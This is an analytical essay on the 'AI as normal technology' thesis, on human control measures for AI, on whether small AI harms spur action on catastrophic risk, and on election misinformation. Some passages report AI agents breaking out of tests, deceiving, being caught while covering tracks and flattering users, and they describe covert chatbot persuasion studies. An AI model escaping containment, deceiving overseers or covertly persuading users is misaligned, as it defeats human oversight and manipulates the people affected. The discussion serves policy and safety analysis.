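The prediction that AI's effects will be slow depends on the time between building a capability and using it. Invention produces new methods, such as large language models, and innovation turns those methods into products. Individuals and firms then decide whether to adopt them. Diffusion, the wider spread of a technology through society, may require firms to reorganise and legislatures to change the law. Narayanan and Kapoor think each stage has its own speed limit, and that AI does most of its good and harm in the later stages.

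Factory owners gained little from electric motors until they redesigned whole factories around the production line. The benefits hardly appeared in productivity statistics for nearly forty years after Thomas Edison's first central power station.

Fear of dangerous mistakes slows the adoption of AI further. The American software company Epic supplied hospitals with a tool to predict sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. It looked accurate in Epic's own tests, but in hospitals it missed two-thirds of cases and swamped doctors with false alarms. One of its inputs was whether a doctor had already prescribed antibiotics, which doctors do once they suspect the disease. AlphaZero, a game-playing program, taught itself chess in hours because losing a game does no harm. Self-driving cars improved through a similar loop of practice and better data, but this took more than two decades because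 mistakes on the road can kill.

Headline figures can also exaggerate how much people use AI. One survey found that 40 percent of American adults used generative AI in August 2024, but that use accounted for between 0.5 and 3.5 percent of working hours.

AI's abilities have grown a great deal since then, but the theory allows for that. Narayanan and Kapoor wrote in *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology* (September 2025) that neither a breakthrough nor a disappointing product should change anyone's mind about their view. Rapid adoption in tasks where errors are dangerous would count against their view.

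### Why they expect people to stay in control

People who fear superintelligence expect capable AI to gain power and then escape human control. They doubt that anyone can stop it from gaining power, so they hope alignment will at least give a powerful system good goals. Narayanan and Kapoor accept that capabilities are likely to rise indefinitely, but they would keep AI systems from gaining power by limiting what those systems can access and do.

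Engineers already have many ways to do this. Under the rule of least privilege, a program can access only what its task requires. Circuit breakers halt a system when it crosses a preset limit. Designers can also make actions reversible and use a simple, reliable program to monitor a more capable one. The plan relies little on human approval of every step, because people would soon approve steps without checking them.

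Narayanan and Kapoor also expect organisations to extend trust in stages. Suppose someone tells a robot to fetch paperclips from the store as quickly as possible, and it breaks traffic laws or tries to steal the paperclips. Its owners would switch it off and redesign it long before anyone let it run a factory. A system that behaved well in tests and badly once it had power would defeat this safeguard. Narayanan and Kapoor knew that leading models already showed some deception, which they called "a mere engineering problem, albeit an important one". They argue that developers can examine a model's internals and use other AI to catch it lying, and that defences outside the model would remain if these methods failed.

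They would handle deliberate misuse in much the same way. A request for a persuasive email can look the same whether it comes from a marketer or a thief, so they would rely mainly on defences outside the model, in spam filters, browsers and staff training. They would guard against bioweapons by restricting and screening purchases of dangerous materials.

Narayanan and Kapoor call catastrophic misalignment, in which an AI acting against its makers' intentions causes a disaster, a speculative risk. They compare it to the asteroid YR4, which astronomers in early 2025 gave about a 2 percent chance of hitting the Earth in 2032. The asteroid was either on course to hit or not, and further measurements settled the question. Misalignment is similar in their view, because the true risk may be zero and research could show this. A 10 percent estimate of nuclear war within a decade is different, because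 it mostly reflects choices that nobody has made yet, so more observation will not settle it.

The asteroid comparison is less reassuring than it may seem. Until the new measurements came in, a 2 percent chance of impact was a good reason to keep watching YR4, and astronomers did. The risk of an AI disaster may also be more like that of nuclear war than that of an asteroid strike, because it depends partly on what thousands of developers, users and criminals will choose to do.

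### Resilience before restriction

Many people who fear superintelligence favour policies that keep powerful AI in few hands, such as licences for developers, export controls and bans on releasing models for anyone to download. Narayanan and Kapoor call this approach nonproliferation. They think it would fail, because knowledge of how to build capable models is already widespread and training costs keep falling. Governments would need ever harsher measures to enforce the limits.

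They also argue that these policies would make AI more dangerous. If thousands of products depended on one or two models, a single flaw would expose them all, much as worms spread through computers running Microsoft Windows in the 2000s. Only researchers at the few licensed companies would have the access that safety work requires. And if AI is a normal technology, its most likely harms come from people and firms using it to gain wealth and power. Concentrating AI in a few companies would make those harms worse.

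Their alternative is resilience, starting with measures that help whatever AI turns out to be, such as early-warning systems, incident reporting, protection for whistleblowers and more technical expertise in government. They also see reducing uncertainty as a policy goal in its own right, so they want governments to fund research into questions such as how criminals actually use AI. They do not trust calculations based on the probability of extinction. Insurers can estimate the chance of a car crash from past crashes, and poker players can work out the odds from the rules, but there are no comparable past cases or known rules for estimating the chance of an AI catastrophe.

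The hardest choices are those where protecting against one future makes the other more dangerous. Releasing models openly spreads power and lets defenders use them, but it could also put a superintelligence beyond anyone's control. Narayanan and Kapoor admit this, recommend such measures only cautiously, and want governments to be ready to change course. Their claim that drastic action would make things much worse applies only if AI is normal, so it cannot settle whether AI is normal.

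### When lower concern is learning

If Narayanan and Kapoor are right, people who have seen defences against small AI harms work can sensibly worry less about an AI takeover or other catastrophe, and it would be a mistake to call them complacent. Many of the same defences would work against large harms, so a bank that replaced its voice checks or a firm that filtered out fraudulent emails would be testing methods that people need against worse attacks.

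But people can also reach the right level of concern by luck. The head teacher who stopped worrying about engineered pathogens because her school had coped with cheating would be no better informed if the pathogen defences happened to be good. Narayanan and Kapoor base their case on how earlier technologies spread and how engineers control dangerous systems, rather than on the quiet years since 2022. Few of the people who have grown calmer about AI are likely to have considered either argument.

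"AI as Normal Technology" argues that if AI is normal, inequality, surveillance, the concentration of power and the decline of the free press become far more important than the catastrophic risks. Even on this view, a public that had stopped worrying about all of these problems would be complacent.

In their *guide*, they likewise wrote that the title did not mean "nothing to see here, move along" and that they did not want to trivialise the task of adapting to AI. They thought "AI as Technology" would have been a better title in an ideal world, but it would not have signalled their opposition to the idea of superintelligence. They noted that chatbots had already surprised most observers by appearing to feed some users' delusions, while the election manipulation that many people predicted had not materialised. They also conceded that their whole thesis might be wrong, and that this would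 be more likely if AI learns to improve itself.

### Objections

Scott Alexander, a blogger who helped to write *AI 2027*, replied to *AI as Normal Technology* in the AI Futures Project's *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology*. He rejects the original paper's claims that advanced AI will spread slowly, that its progress has strict speed limits and that superintelligence is meaningless or impossible. He also argues that control without alignment is not enough, and that policymakers cannot set "speculative" risks aside and should prepare for risks that are still some way off.

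Narayanan and Kapoor think trained people are near the limit of what any mind could do in some important tasks, such as forecasting elections, because much of the remaining error is chance. Alexander replied that human abilities evolved on the African savanna, where nothing rewarded the best possible forecasts, so there is no reason to expect people to be near that limit. The *guide* answers that he misread Narayanan and Kapoor, who think human ability comes from tools, including AI, and that a trained team with fairly simple software can get nearly everything out of the available data.

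This reply protects the claim but weakens it, because AI can hardly ever beat a "human" side that may always use the latest AI. For control, it matters whether the people on the team still contribute anything. In chess, a person working with a computer could beat the computer alone for some years, until the person became a hindrance. Narayanan and Kapoor accept this about chess but think it is a special case, because chess rewards fast calculation and most work does not. But predicting the shapes of proteins was not mainly a matter of speed, and AI did it far better than human experts had.

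Alexander also thinks much depends on recursive self-improvement, in which AI does the research that makes AI better. Narayanan and Kapoor think it would not lead to superintelligence, because the barriers to building and using powerful systems lie outside the systems, in laws, experiments and institutions. *AI is not a normal technology* (theahura, 2026) reduces the dispute to whether AI can come to do everything people can, which would leave no jobs for anyone. That may be the central question for jobs, but not for safety, because a very capable system could still have narrow permissions.

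The most important objection for catastrophic risk concerns attackers. Hospitals adopt AI slowly because they have patients, lawyers and regulators, but a terrorist group has none of these. A critic named Thompson argues that AI's risks are abnormal because they are emergent and unknown even to developers, and that this justifies extraordinary regulation. In their reply, *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention*, Narayanan and Kapoor agree that an attacker can do harm without going through slow organisational adoption, and they propose resilience as the answer.

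Slow diffusion therefore does not make engineered pathogens less worrying, because protection against them depends entirely on the defences. Narayanan and Kapoor themselves note the long-standing complaint that governments massively underinvest in preventing pandemics. Biological defences may work against AI-assisted attackers as well as others, but people have little reason to think those defences are already good enough.

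### Predictions put to the test

Narayanan and Kapoor's essay makes some testable forecasts, including that AI would not meaningfully outperform trained people at persuading others to act against their own interests. In *AI systems out-persuade expert humans* (June 2026), Hackenburg and colleagues found that AI was more persuasive than debate champions and nearly three times as effective as professional canvassers at raising real donations.

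This does not strictly refute the prediction. In 2025 Narayanan and Kapoor had already discounted tests in which people gave up a £20 bonus to charity, because, they said, people often give to charity anyway. But they also said that people are already close to the limit at persuasion, which is hard to believe now that AI has outperformed professionals by such a margin. The narrower claim may never get a fair test, because no ethics board would let researchers talk volunteers into seriously harming themselves. The result also weakens their case that people can control AI, since they had said control would be much easier if fears of superhuman persuasion proved unfounded.

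Their other forecast, that AI would not meaningfully outperform trained people at predicting events such as elections, has held so far. The Forecasting Research Institute, which compares the two, finds that models have overtaken the median member of the public but still trail the best human forecasters by about a fifth. On the institute's trend line, models match the best forecasters around mid-2027.

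Their predictions about the behaviour of AI companies were less accurate. In April 2025 they expected market forces to be the main thing keeping people in control, because poorly controlled AI would make too many errors to make business sense. In the Hugging Face break-in, OpenAI, one of the leading companies, failed to contain its own systems.

### What the authors changed in 2026

In *What will be left for us to work on?*, a July 2026 talk to machine-learning researchers in Seoul, Narayanan (2026) still thought the framework was sound and said it would hold "unless and until" there was some discontinuity, such as recursive self-improvement. He took that possibility seriously but was not "particularly losing sleep over it".

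The incidents at OpenAI and Anthropic led Kapoor and Narayanan (2026) to a longer reassessment in September, in *The AI-as-Normal-Technology view of loss-of-control incidents*. They admitted that they had paid too little attention to dangers that arise while companies are developing and testing models, and had been too confident that companies would take basic precautions. They also said they had underplayed "jaggedness", the tendency of AI to be strong in one field and weak in another, and so had underestimated how fast its hacking skills could improve.

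The admission about testing affects the core of the theory. Their guide had said that risks arise when people deploy AI, not when companies develop it, so the speed of development was less of a worry. An agent that breaks out of a test harms outsiders before anyone has adopted it, so none of the slow stages protects them.

They have also become less confident about control. In 2025 they wrote that controlling AI without aligning it "doesn't even seem particularly hard". A year later they wrote that control "is not a solved problem" and would keep up with more capable agents only if companies and governments invested enough. They now want AI companies to be liable for what their agents do, and they see standards for how companies run themselves as an important way to slow the frontier. They still think that known methods would have prevented the Hugging Face break-in, and that spending on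 control does more good than spending on alignment.

They also claim that the incidents give their view some support. They had predicted that AI would not jump suddenly from harmless to catastrophic, and these agents misbehaved in public while they were still far from causing serious harm and bad at covering their tracks. This is evidence against Yudkowsky and Soares, who expect dangerous systems to kill everyone, leaving no one to learn from them. But the evidence includes only agents that someone caught, so it would miss any system that hid its tracks well.

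In November, Kapoor and Narayanan started the Societal Transformation and AI Bottlenecks Lab, a research organisation, with Rishi Bommasani. In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026) expect capabilities to keep improving quickly and say that institutions "need serious reforms". They call resilience the most neglected defence, which is a warning because their case for calm depends on it. They also plan regular tests of whether AI can do open-ended research. In the first test, expert reviewers rejected the papers that AI agents had written.

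Narayanan and Kapoor have kept their theory of how AI affects society but have become more worried about one danger, AI-driven hacking. They had published specific predictions, so they could see which ones had failed. Readers reassured by their essay in 2025 would have reason to share their later worry too.

### The phrase in public debate

The essay's title is better known than its argument. In his Seoul talk, Narayanan complained that people assume they know what "normal" means, and insisted that he was not comparing AI to a hammer or a toothbrush. In *Refusing "Normal Technology"*, a talk on AI in education, Watters (2026) objected to the word's rhetorical effect.

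Some people use "normal technology" to mean that little needs to change. Course material from Aalborg University in Denmark says Narayanan and Kapoor think existing institutions are sufficient to keep people in control, and adds that if AI is "normal", Denmark can rely more heavily on adapting existing regulation. Narayanan and Kapoor do favour building on existing rules, but they also think institutions need serious reform. Vinsel (2026), in *GenAI as Normal Technology Adoption*, told a conference of historians that people are taking up generative AI in the most normal way imaginable, "boring even". This claim is about adoption, and it could be true even if AI companies were losing control of their agents. OpenAI uses the phrase more carefully, to describe only one of two possible futures.

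American officials who want to leave AI alone have mostly argued in other terms. *White House is isolated in brushing off AI safety* (Gold, 2026) reports President Trump's call to leave AI "exactly where it is". Vice President Vance said Americans "should not be scared" and called AI companies' requests for regulation a "Trojan horse" (Sunil, 2026, *JD Vance rejects calls to slow AI development*). But he also wanted Congress and the White House to agree on some rules that address the risks and keep the country ahead of China (IANS, 2026, *Vance questions AI firms' push for regulation*). In July, Sriram Krishnan, the outgoing White House adviser on AI, ruled out formal licensing (PYMNTS, 2026, *White House Adviser Says Trump Won't Create 'FDA for AI'*).

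Trump opposes strict AI rules for nearly the opposite reasons to Narayanan and Kapoor. *Artificial or 'Super Intelligent'?* (Sinha, 2026) reports that Trump told the United Nations in September that AI should be called "super intelligence" and that whoever wins it wins. He wants few restrictions because he thinks the prize is extraordinary, while Narayanan and Kapoor doubt that superintelligence is even a coherent idea. An official's opposition to strict rules is therefore poor evidence that the official has come to see AI as ordinary.

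Gyges (2026), in *AI Isn't That Dangerous*, a newsletter essay from late November, is closer to their position. Gyges argues that people can simply switch off a misbehaving AI, and that AI companies need the kind of supervision that airlines, pharmacists and banks already have. Gyges cites one big incident in July and none since as evidence that supervision works, and credits companies with watching their systems more closely. They may well be doing so, but four months without another big incident could also be luck, and the experiments on near misses suggest that people are bad at telling luck from safety.

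## The case that familiar harms make large risks easier to act on

Michael Grayston, an evangelical pastor in Austin, Texas, came to see AI as a moral danger when he heard that a chatbot companion had nearly destroyed a marriage. Jack Gardner, a musician in Idaho, discovered that AI had made songs with copyrighted music, and started a local group with his wife to call for AI laws. Bart and Amy Snyder, who farm in Indiana, campaigned to unseat three county officials who had supported a data centre 300 yards from their home. None of them had been politically active before, the Miami Herald reported.

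Some people who fear an AI catastrophe welcome those whose concern about AI began with familiar harms. They think concrete harms reach people who are unmoved by talk of extinction, and that worry about one AI danger adds to worry about others. Governments that deal with small harms also gain reporting systems, expertise and political allies, which they could use to address catastrophic risk before a disaster happens. Some of these claims have much better evidence than others.

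### Harms that people can picture

The fullest version of the argument about communication comes from campaigners who want the public to demand stronger AI rules. Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025), in *From Catastrophic to Concrete*, start from a disappointment. Famous scientists and company heads had warned of extinction since 2023, yet Google searches for "AI extinction" stayed very low. Searches for "AI regulation" were near zero until August 2025, when newspapers covered the suicide of Adam Raine, a Californian 16-year-old who had confided in a chatbot. The campaigners give three reasons why warnings of extinction fail:

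- People avoid thoughts of their own death. According to terror management theory, a body of work in psychology, reminders of death make people anxious, and they defend themselves by clinging to what they already believe and dismissing the message. A slogan such as "if anyone builds it, everyone dies" may get attention and then rejection.
- People underestimate anything that keeps doubling. In the old story, a ruler agrees to put one grain on the first square of a chessboard, two on the second, four on the third and so on, and finds that the last square alone needs about nine quintillion. Even educated people who know about this bias fall for it. A forecast in which AI improves itself ever faster therefore feels unrealistic to them.
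- People engage more with information that they can connect to their own lives. Nobody has lived through an AI takeover, and the nearest examples are films like *The Terminator*, which make it look like fantasy.

Trippenbach and colleagues concede that they have no direct experimental evidence that these mechanisms operate for AI. The three mechanisms also seem unequal. People wanted to read about a teenager's suicide even though it concerned death, although not their own. *The Day After*, a 1983 television film about nuclear war, moved public opinion even though it showed something close to the end of the world. Trippenbach and colleagues attribute its success to the pictures of Hiroshima and Nagasaki that every schoolchild had seen, and to many viewers' memories of the bombed cities of the Second World War.

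If that is right, the main obstacle is the lack of a reference point. The film would then be good historical support for the whole view, because people understood an unprecedented catastrophe through a smaller one they had known. But a burned city resembles a nuclear war much more closely than a deepfake resembles an engineered pandemic.

When Trippenbach and colleagues tested messages on American adults, those about jobs and children did best and those about extinction did worst. Legislators may respond differently. *Extinction risk is not the right first sentence*, a 2026 post on the Effective Altruism Forum, reaches the same conclusion about the public but credits three staff at the campaign group ControlAI with persuading more than a hundred British parliamentarians to back AI safety measures by talking about catastrophe. A politician in a private briefing has more time to follow an argument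 than a voter reading a headline.

The same post contrasts two events from early 2026. PauseAI, a group that campaigns on extinction risk, drew about 300 people to its largest protest. A petition against a data centre in a small Pennsylvania town gathered more than 1,800 signatures and ended the project. The comparison is a little unfair, since signing a petition is easier than travelling to a protest in London, and the town had something it could win within months.

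### Do worries about AI compete?

In 2023 many critics of the AI industry, and some people inside it, complained that talk of extinction distracted from present harms. Joy Buolamwini, founder of the Algorithmic Justice League, which campaigns against biased software, said that it shifted resources and legislative attention away from those harms. The reply is that worrying about one AI harm makes people worry more about others. A family that finds damp in a new house probably worries more about the wiring too, because it now distrusts the builder.

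The record since then mostly supports the reply. President Biden's executive order of October 2023 covered bias, fraud, privacy and lost jobs as well as the most powerful models. Google searches for "algorithmic bias" and "AI ethics" rose after the warnings that spring. The Ford Foundation gave Buolamwini's group $1.33 million over three years in August 2023, compared with $570,000 over five years in 2021. This evidence is weak because interest in AI was rising generally, which could have hidden some distraction, and because foundations decide on grants slowly. Britain's AI Safety Summit that November also devoted most of its sessions on risk to catastrophic risks. Still, Narayanan, who had believed the warnings were a distraction, has said publicly that he was wrong.

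But all this concerns whether fear of extinction reduces worry about present harms, while the complacency view is that present harms reduce fear of extinction. In Hoes and Gilardi's experiments, headlines about catastrophe did not reduce worry about immediate harms, but the effect need not be the same in the other direction. Someone who fears superintelligence has a reason to care when a chatbot misbehaves, because it shows how poorly companies control their models, whereas someone angry about deepfakes may have no view on superintelligence.

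Halting the development of stronger models would also slow the spread of better deepfakes, but banning deepfakes would not help prevent an AI takeover. In politics, one worry can discredit another by association. Some people who fear extinction from AI complain that the Trump administration now dislikes even the word "safety" because officials connect it with campaigns against bias.

### Focusing events and policy windows

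Political scientists have studied for decades how a single event can change what governments do. Thomas Birkland, in *After Disaster*, calls sudden calamities that make citizens and officials pay more attention to a problem "focusing events", and compares earthquakes, hurricanes, oil spills and nuclear accidents. John Kingdon's theory of 1984, which Signé (2026), in *From agenda setting to policy adoption*, reviews for the Brookings Institution, explains why some of these events lead to laws. Kingdon described three streams that usually flow separately:

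- Problems: something convinces officials that a situation needs their attention.
- Policies: experts work out proposals, often years before anyone wants them.
- Politics: elections, lobbying and the public mood make action attractive or dangerous.

The three may come together for a short time, which Kingdon called a policy window. Advocates he called policy entrepreneurs wait for such moments with a proposal ready.

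Supporters like to cite a British case that began with Molly Russell, a 14-year-old who killed herself in 2017 after Instagram had shown her harmful posts. Her father campaigned for years, and a coroner concluded in 2022 that online content had contributed to her death. Officials already had a proposal to make platforms responsible for what they showed, and child safety had support in every party. The Online Safety Act followed in 2023. It covers far more than Instagram, and Ofcom, the regulator, can extend its codes without a new act of Parliament. After people used Elon Musk's chatbot Grok to make sexual images of real people, the government extended the law to AI chatbots. More than half a million people signed a petition to repeal the Act, but Parliament refused.

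So one concrete harm produced an institution whose powers kept growing, but they grew to cover similar harms. Ofcom now deals with what chatbots show to children, which is quite a different problem from whether a model can help someone design a virus.

Many focusing events achieve nothing. Signé reports Birkland's later finding that they do not automatically open policy windows, and that much depends on whether the public was already interested, the cause is clear and organised groups are ready to act. Getting a problem onto the agenda also does not guarantee a law. Covid-19 led governments to negotiate a Pandemic Agreement, but their interest faded before most of them had paid for better defences.

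A 2024 study by Schiff, which Signé also describes, found that public attention on social media influenced how much Congress attended to AI, but only when people discussed the economy, not AI's ethics. Schiff did not test discussion of catastrophic risk. If lawmakers respond mainly to economic complaints, anger about jobs may get AI onto the agenda without giving anyone much influence over which of its dangers Congress considers.

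Small harms may help most by getting proposals ready that also apply to larger risks. Trippenbach and colleagues list rules that a suicide linked to a chatbot could justify: safety tests before release, independent audits, legal liability, transparency and protection for whistleblowers. Each could also apply to a model that might help someone develop a biological weapon. The legal duty to test and an inspector's right to see the results would carry over, but the expertise would not. Checking how a chatbot answers a desperate teenager takes child psychologists, while checking what it knows about viruses takes virologists, who may have to work in secret.

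### Learning from small incidents

An agency that collects reports of AI fraud or faulty chatbots could also spot early signs of something worse, depending on which events it counts. The public AI Incident Database includes events in which AI nearly caused harm. *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance* (2026) notes that recent laws tend to define narrower categories tied to actual harm. Under such a law, a company might have to report a chatbot that injured one customer but not a model that almost escaped from a test.

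Other industries have solved parts of this problem. *Designing escalation criteria for international AI incident response* (2026) points to existing systems for reporting near misses and for raising an alarm before any harm occurs. European rules for banks' computer systems also combine incidents that share a root cause, so fifty small failures can count as one large one. Kasirzadeh's idea of accumulative risk would call for the same approach. The EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI already commits its signatories to reporting incidents that involve systemic risks.

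An agency can also learn the wrong priorities from experience with small harms. *AI Incident Monitoring through a Public Health Lens* (2026) proposes sorting types of incident much as health officials sort diseases. Fast-growing types would get investigators at once, while types that are rare or have never occurred might get only "passive horizon scanning". This is a sensible way to spend a small budget on fraud, but it would put an AI-designed pandemic at the bottom of the list until the first one began. Wiener expects this neglect from people who learn only by experience.

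Companies also don't always learn much from their own failures. Sycophancy, the tendency of chatbots to flatter users and agree with them, was still a problem in August 2025, months after well-publicised cases of users suffering psychosis or killing themselves. In *Will there be warning shots?*, Yudkowsky and Soares take this as evidence that developers reduce bad behaviour without finding out what causes it. If they are right, companies could patch small failures for ten years and still understand little about why they happen. This view may be too pessimistic, since a company can learn to detect and contain a fault that it cannot explain, as doctors did with many diseases.

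### Allies with different worries

Public opinion has little effect on law when nobody organises it. Martin Gilens and Benjamin Page studied nearly 1,800 American policy questions and found that average citizens' wishes had almost no independent influence, while organised interests had considerable influence. The hope is that small harms will lead people to organise. In March 2026 a new conservative coalition, including the Heritage Foundation and the National Center on Sexual Exploitation, announced that it would spend at least eight figures that year on lobbying and advertising for tougher AI rules, according to Axios' *New conservative group launches push for tougher AI rules* (2026). People who campaign on extinction have little comparable. *AI safety needs a different kind of movement* argues that almost no major AI safety organisation has worked on building coalitions.

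Max Tegmark, a physicist who founded the Future of Life Institute, has tried to join concern about familiar harms with concern about catastrophic risk. In 2023 his institute called for a pause in training the largest models. In March 2026 he helped coordinate *The Pro-Human AI Declaration* (2026), whose signatories include the AI scientist Yoshua Bengio, Donald Trump's former strategist Steve Bannon and Barack Obama's former national security adviser Susan Rice. The declaration begins with people losing their places as carers, companions and workers, then moves on to power passing to "unaccountable institutions and their machines". According to Dawn's *Left, right and faithful unite to demand human control over AI* (2026), it has 34 principles under five headings, one of which is keeping humans in charge.

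Tegmark explained the strategy to Canadian members of Parliament, in testimony reproduced on openparliament.ca. He would start with child safety, because it is "so incredibly politically salient and winnable right now". Once governments had agreed to treat AI "like any other industry", they could add further safety standards.

Tegmark's plan is to make legislators see AI as an ordinary regulated product, which should alarm anyone who fears complacency. He has in mind industries like pharmaceuticals, where companies must show independent experts that a product does more good than harm before they sell it. Applied to frontier models, that rule would be stricter than any AI law in force. But legislators who agree that AI is like any other industry could just as easily choose a lightly regulated one as their model.

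Broad alliances also include people who reject their allies' main concern. One reader of the forum post on extinction replied that the risk is "massively overblown" and that he would never join a movement devoted solely to it, though he would join one against harms people can already see. His support would help pass a law on chatbots and children, but he might well oppose a later one that limited how capable models may become.

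### Acting before a disaster

According to an argument that circulated in August 2026, governments could take serious action on AI risk before an AI kills a large number of people. Many people who work on AI risk assume they won't, and a few even hope for such an event. The argument is that politicians could wait for a Chernobyl or an 11 September because their own lives were not obviously at stake, whereas an AI that killed everyone would kill them too. Once they understand this, they should treat the risk as they treat a possible war with a rival power. Governments grasped what nuclear weapons could do before anyone had detonated one, and after 1945 the United States and the Soviet Union both professed to want complete nuclear disarmament.

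The nuclear example shows that leaders can act on a danger that nobody has yet experienced, but the way they acted is much less encouraging. The governments that first understood the bomb hurried to build it because they feared an enemy would build it first, and disarmament talks failed while both sides built thousands more. A president who became convinced that superintelligence was possible and dangerous might conclude that his own country needed to have it.

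Others replied that politicians and voters will not reason their way to this fear. They argued that such beliefs are largely emotional, and that people change them after a visceral experience, seldom after reading history and almost never after an abstract prediction. They thought the experience need not be real, and that a detailed scenario, a film or even a video game might be enough. One example is *Slaughterbots*, a 2017 short film about swarms of tiny killer drones.

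Sputnik fits both sides of this exchange fairly well. *Warning shots risk in the age of epistemological collapse* recounts that most Americans had been vaguely aware of the Soviet atom bomb, the hydrogen bomb and the missile test of August 1957, but none of these had made a deep impression. In October a small, harmless satellite filled them with awe and fear, and the result was again a race. People reacted without any deaths, but they needed something they could see in the sky.

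*Warning shots for AI existential risk*, a 2026 post on the forum LessWrong, sets out tests for whether an alarming event would help. People must notice the event, be surprised by it, blame AI for it, and respond by turning against further AI development instead of asking for more. The post compares two cyberattacks. The 2015 attack on Ukraine's power companies was technically impressive and left about 230,000 people without electricity for a few hours, but few people outside the security profession remember it. The 2021 attack on the Colonial Pipeline in the United States hit only the company's billing systems, but the company stopped pumping fuel, drivers queued for petrol and the White House stepped in.

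Small harms that interrupt everyday life can therefore be vivid enough to make a government act. But small harms can also arrive so steadily that they never cause a shock, which the post predicts for AI-assisted hacking. It also predicts that any backlash would lead people to buy AI for defence. It concludes that there may never be a warning shot that prompts an adequate response, and that nobody should wait for one.

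### When concern stays where it started

The movement against data centres is the largest AI has provoked so far, and it is mostly about electricity and water. In *The New Coalition Taking on Big Tech’s AI Data Centers* (2026), Food & Water Watch celebrates at least a dozen proposals stopped in Indiana, at least 17 local moratoria in North Carolina and a Pennsylvania bill for a three-year pause in permits. A company could meet most of these objections by bringing its own clean power and recycling its water, or by building somewhere else, but the models it trained would be just as dangerous. Fewer data centres might slow AI down a little, but that would be a side effect, and nobody would defend it once utility bills came down.

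Anger about jobs can end in the same way, with retraining schemes and better unemployment pay, and fear for children can end with age limits. Trippenbach and colleagues warn that parental controls and content warnings might "pacify public concern without building institutional capacity". This is the complacency view, but they still recommend starting with small harms. They think the result depends on whether campaigners present each harm as a sign that AI as a whole needs governing, and they admit that opponents could dismiss the effort as a moral panic.

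Trippenbach and colleagues cite the environmental movement as a hopeful precedent, though they call the comparison a heuristic and not a prediction. Campaigners gradually combined air pollution, species loss and energy supply, once separate concerns, into one cause. Rich countries also began to address climate change after they had started to get their air pollution under control, so progress on a visible local harm did not stop people from worrying about a distant global one. But this took decades, during which climate scientists kept supplying evidence that did not depend on anyone's memory of smog, and people who expect dangerous AI within a few years don't expect to have that long.

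A survey taken at one moment cannot settle whether concern about familiar harms extends to catastrophic risks. Trippenbach and colleagues describe a group they call World Guardians, about 31 million people across five countries, who worry about AI in warfare, AI in politics and the loss of human relationships. These people may simply worry about many things. Following the same people over time would give better evidence. If the Snyders and others like them were more willing a year later to sign a petition about engineered pathogens than neighbours who had never fought a data centre, their concern would have spread. Organisations' budgets would be even clearer evidence, for example if a child-safety coalition began to spend its own money on tests for loss of control. A legislator who moved from bills on familiar harms to bills on catastrophic risk would also be strong evidence.

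The view could also be right without anyone's concern spreading. A regulator that gained the power to inspect AI companies because of harm to children could one day use it to stop the release of a model that helps make weapons, even if parents had never thought about weapons. The first law would have to give inspectors access to the models themselves and the authority to block a release, which a rule that only required chatbots to check users' ages would not do.

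## What the record on misinformation, cheating and fraud shows about larger risks

The three positions disagree about what coping with small AI harms does to people, but they all assume that societies have coped. Coping can mean managing a harm, as when a bank closes a loophole, or only tolerating it, as when a university knows its students cheat and marks their essays as before. Other harms keep growing while daily life carries on.

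### Misinformation

In January 2024, as dozens of countries prepared to vote, the World Economic Forum's survey of nearly 1,500 experts ranked misinformation and disinformation as the most severe global risk of the next two years. According to The Fulcrum's *AI Disinformation Could Be One of the Biggest Threats* (2026), many people in the United States expected the "first AI election", with many deepfakes and fabricated evidence of fraud.

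Days before the New Hampshire primary, thousands of Democrats got a phone call in which an AI copy of Joe Biden's voice told them not to vote. The federal telecoms regulator ruled within weeks that the law on robocalls covered AI voices, and later fined the consultant responsible $6 million. But researchers who looked for effects on election results found very little. Sam Stockwell and colleagues at the Alan Turing Institute in London counted only 27 pieces of AI content that went viral during the British, French and European Parliament elections, and saw no sign that any of them had changed an outcome. Kapoor and Narayanan reviewed 78 election deepfakes that the magazine WIRED had collected from around the world and found no intent to deceive in half of them. They had an interest in this result because it suits their view of AI, but other counts from that year were also low.

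The American midterms of November 2026 were a harder test, because campaigns had started to buy AI ads in bulk. Xinhua's *How AI muddies the waters ahead of U.S. midterm elections?* (2026) reported that by October the Wesleyan Media Project, which tracks political advertising, had identified 220 AI ads worth more than $137 million, compared with $50,000 in the 2024 cycle. One ad showed Abdul El-Sayed, a Democratic candidate for the Senate, laughing at a card that read "Death to America". Deck's *Political campaigns spent $187 million promoting AI-generated ads in the 2026 midterms* (2026) reported that groups affiliated with the Republicans placed 90 percent of the ads.

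In *AI-generated political ads didn't sway voters but they're probably not going anywhere*, a report for the broadcaster NPR, Javaid (2026) claims that the ads did not sway voters. James Talarico, one of the most deepfaked candidates in the country, won his Senate race in Texas, and Republicans lost at every level. These results fit the claim but don't prove it, because Republicans, who bought most of the ads, might have lost by more without them. Measuring the effect would require comparing similar voters who did and did not see the ads. After the vote, Bode and Groome (2026) wrote in *What We Now Know About AI and Elections* that fundamental questions about how well the technology works were still open.

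Experiments can isolate the effect, and they show that AI persuades people quite well under the right conditions. Chen, Kalla and Le (2026), in *Benchmarking Political Persuasion Risks Across Frontier Large Language Models*, ran two survey experiments with 19,145 people and found that leading chatbots moved opinion more than standard campaign advertisements did. Conversation seems to make the difference. In *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (2025), talking with a chatbot shifted British participants' views by roughly ten points on a hundred-point scale, while a fixed AI-written message shifted them by about seven. For one of the models, around 40 percent of the effect remained a month later. *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions* (2026) reports sizeable effects on behaviour as well as on opinions.

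All these participants had agreed to a conversation in which the AI argued openly. Many people worry more about a chatbot that tries to persuade them without saying so while it helps with recipes and spreadsheets. In *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views* (November 2026), Yamil Velez, Patrick Nikolovski and Joshua Kalla gave 3,160 people a chatbot that covertly argued against their views on an economic policy whenever the subject came up. After eight weeks, opinion had moved by the equivalent of 1 percentage point, compared with 21 points after a single openly persuasive conversation.

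This is the most reassuring finding in the record on misinformation, though it concerns one policy in one experiment. A one-point shift could still decide a close election if one company tilted a chatbot that most voters used. Voters are also starting to ask AI about elections. In a survey by the American Association of Political Consultants Foundation, which Xinhua also reports, only 1 percent called AI their most credible source on elections, but one in five planned to use it to look into a race. Javaid (2026) adds in *Postmortem of AI ads* that the data AI companies gathered in this cycle will help campaigns aim future ads at very narrow audiences.

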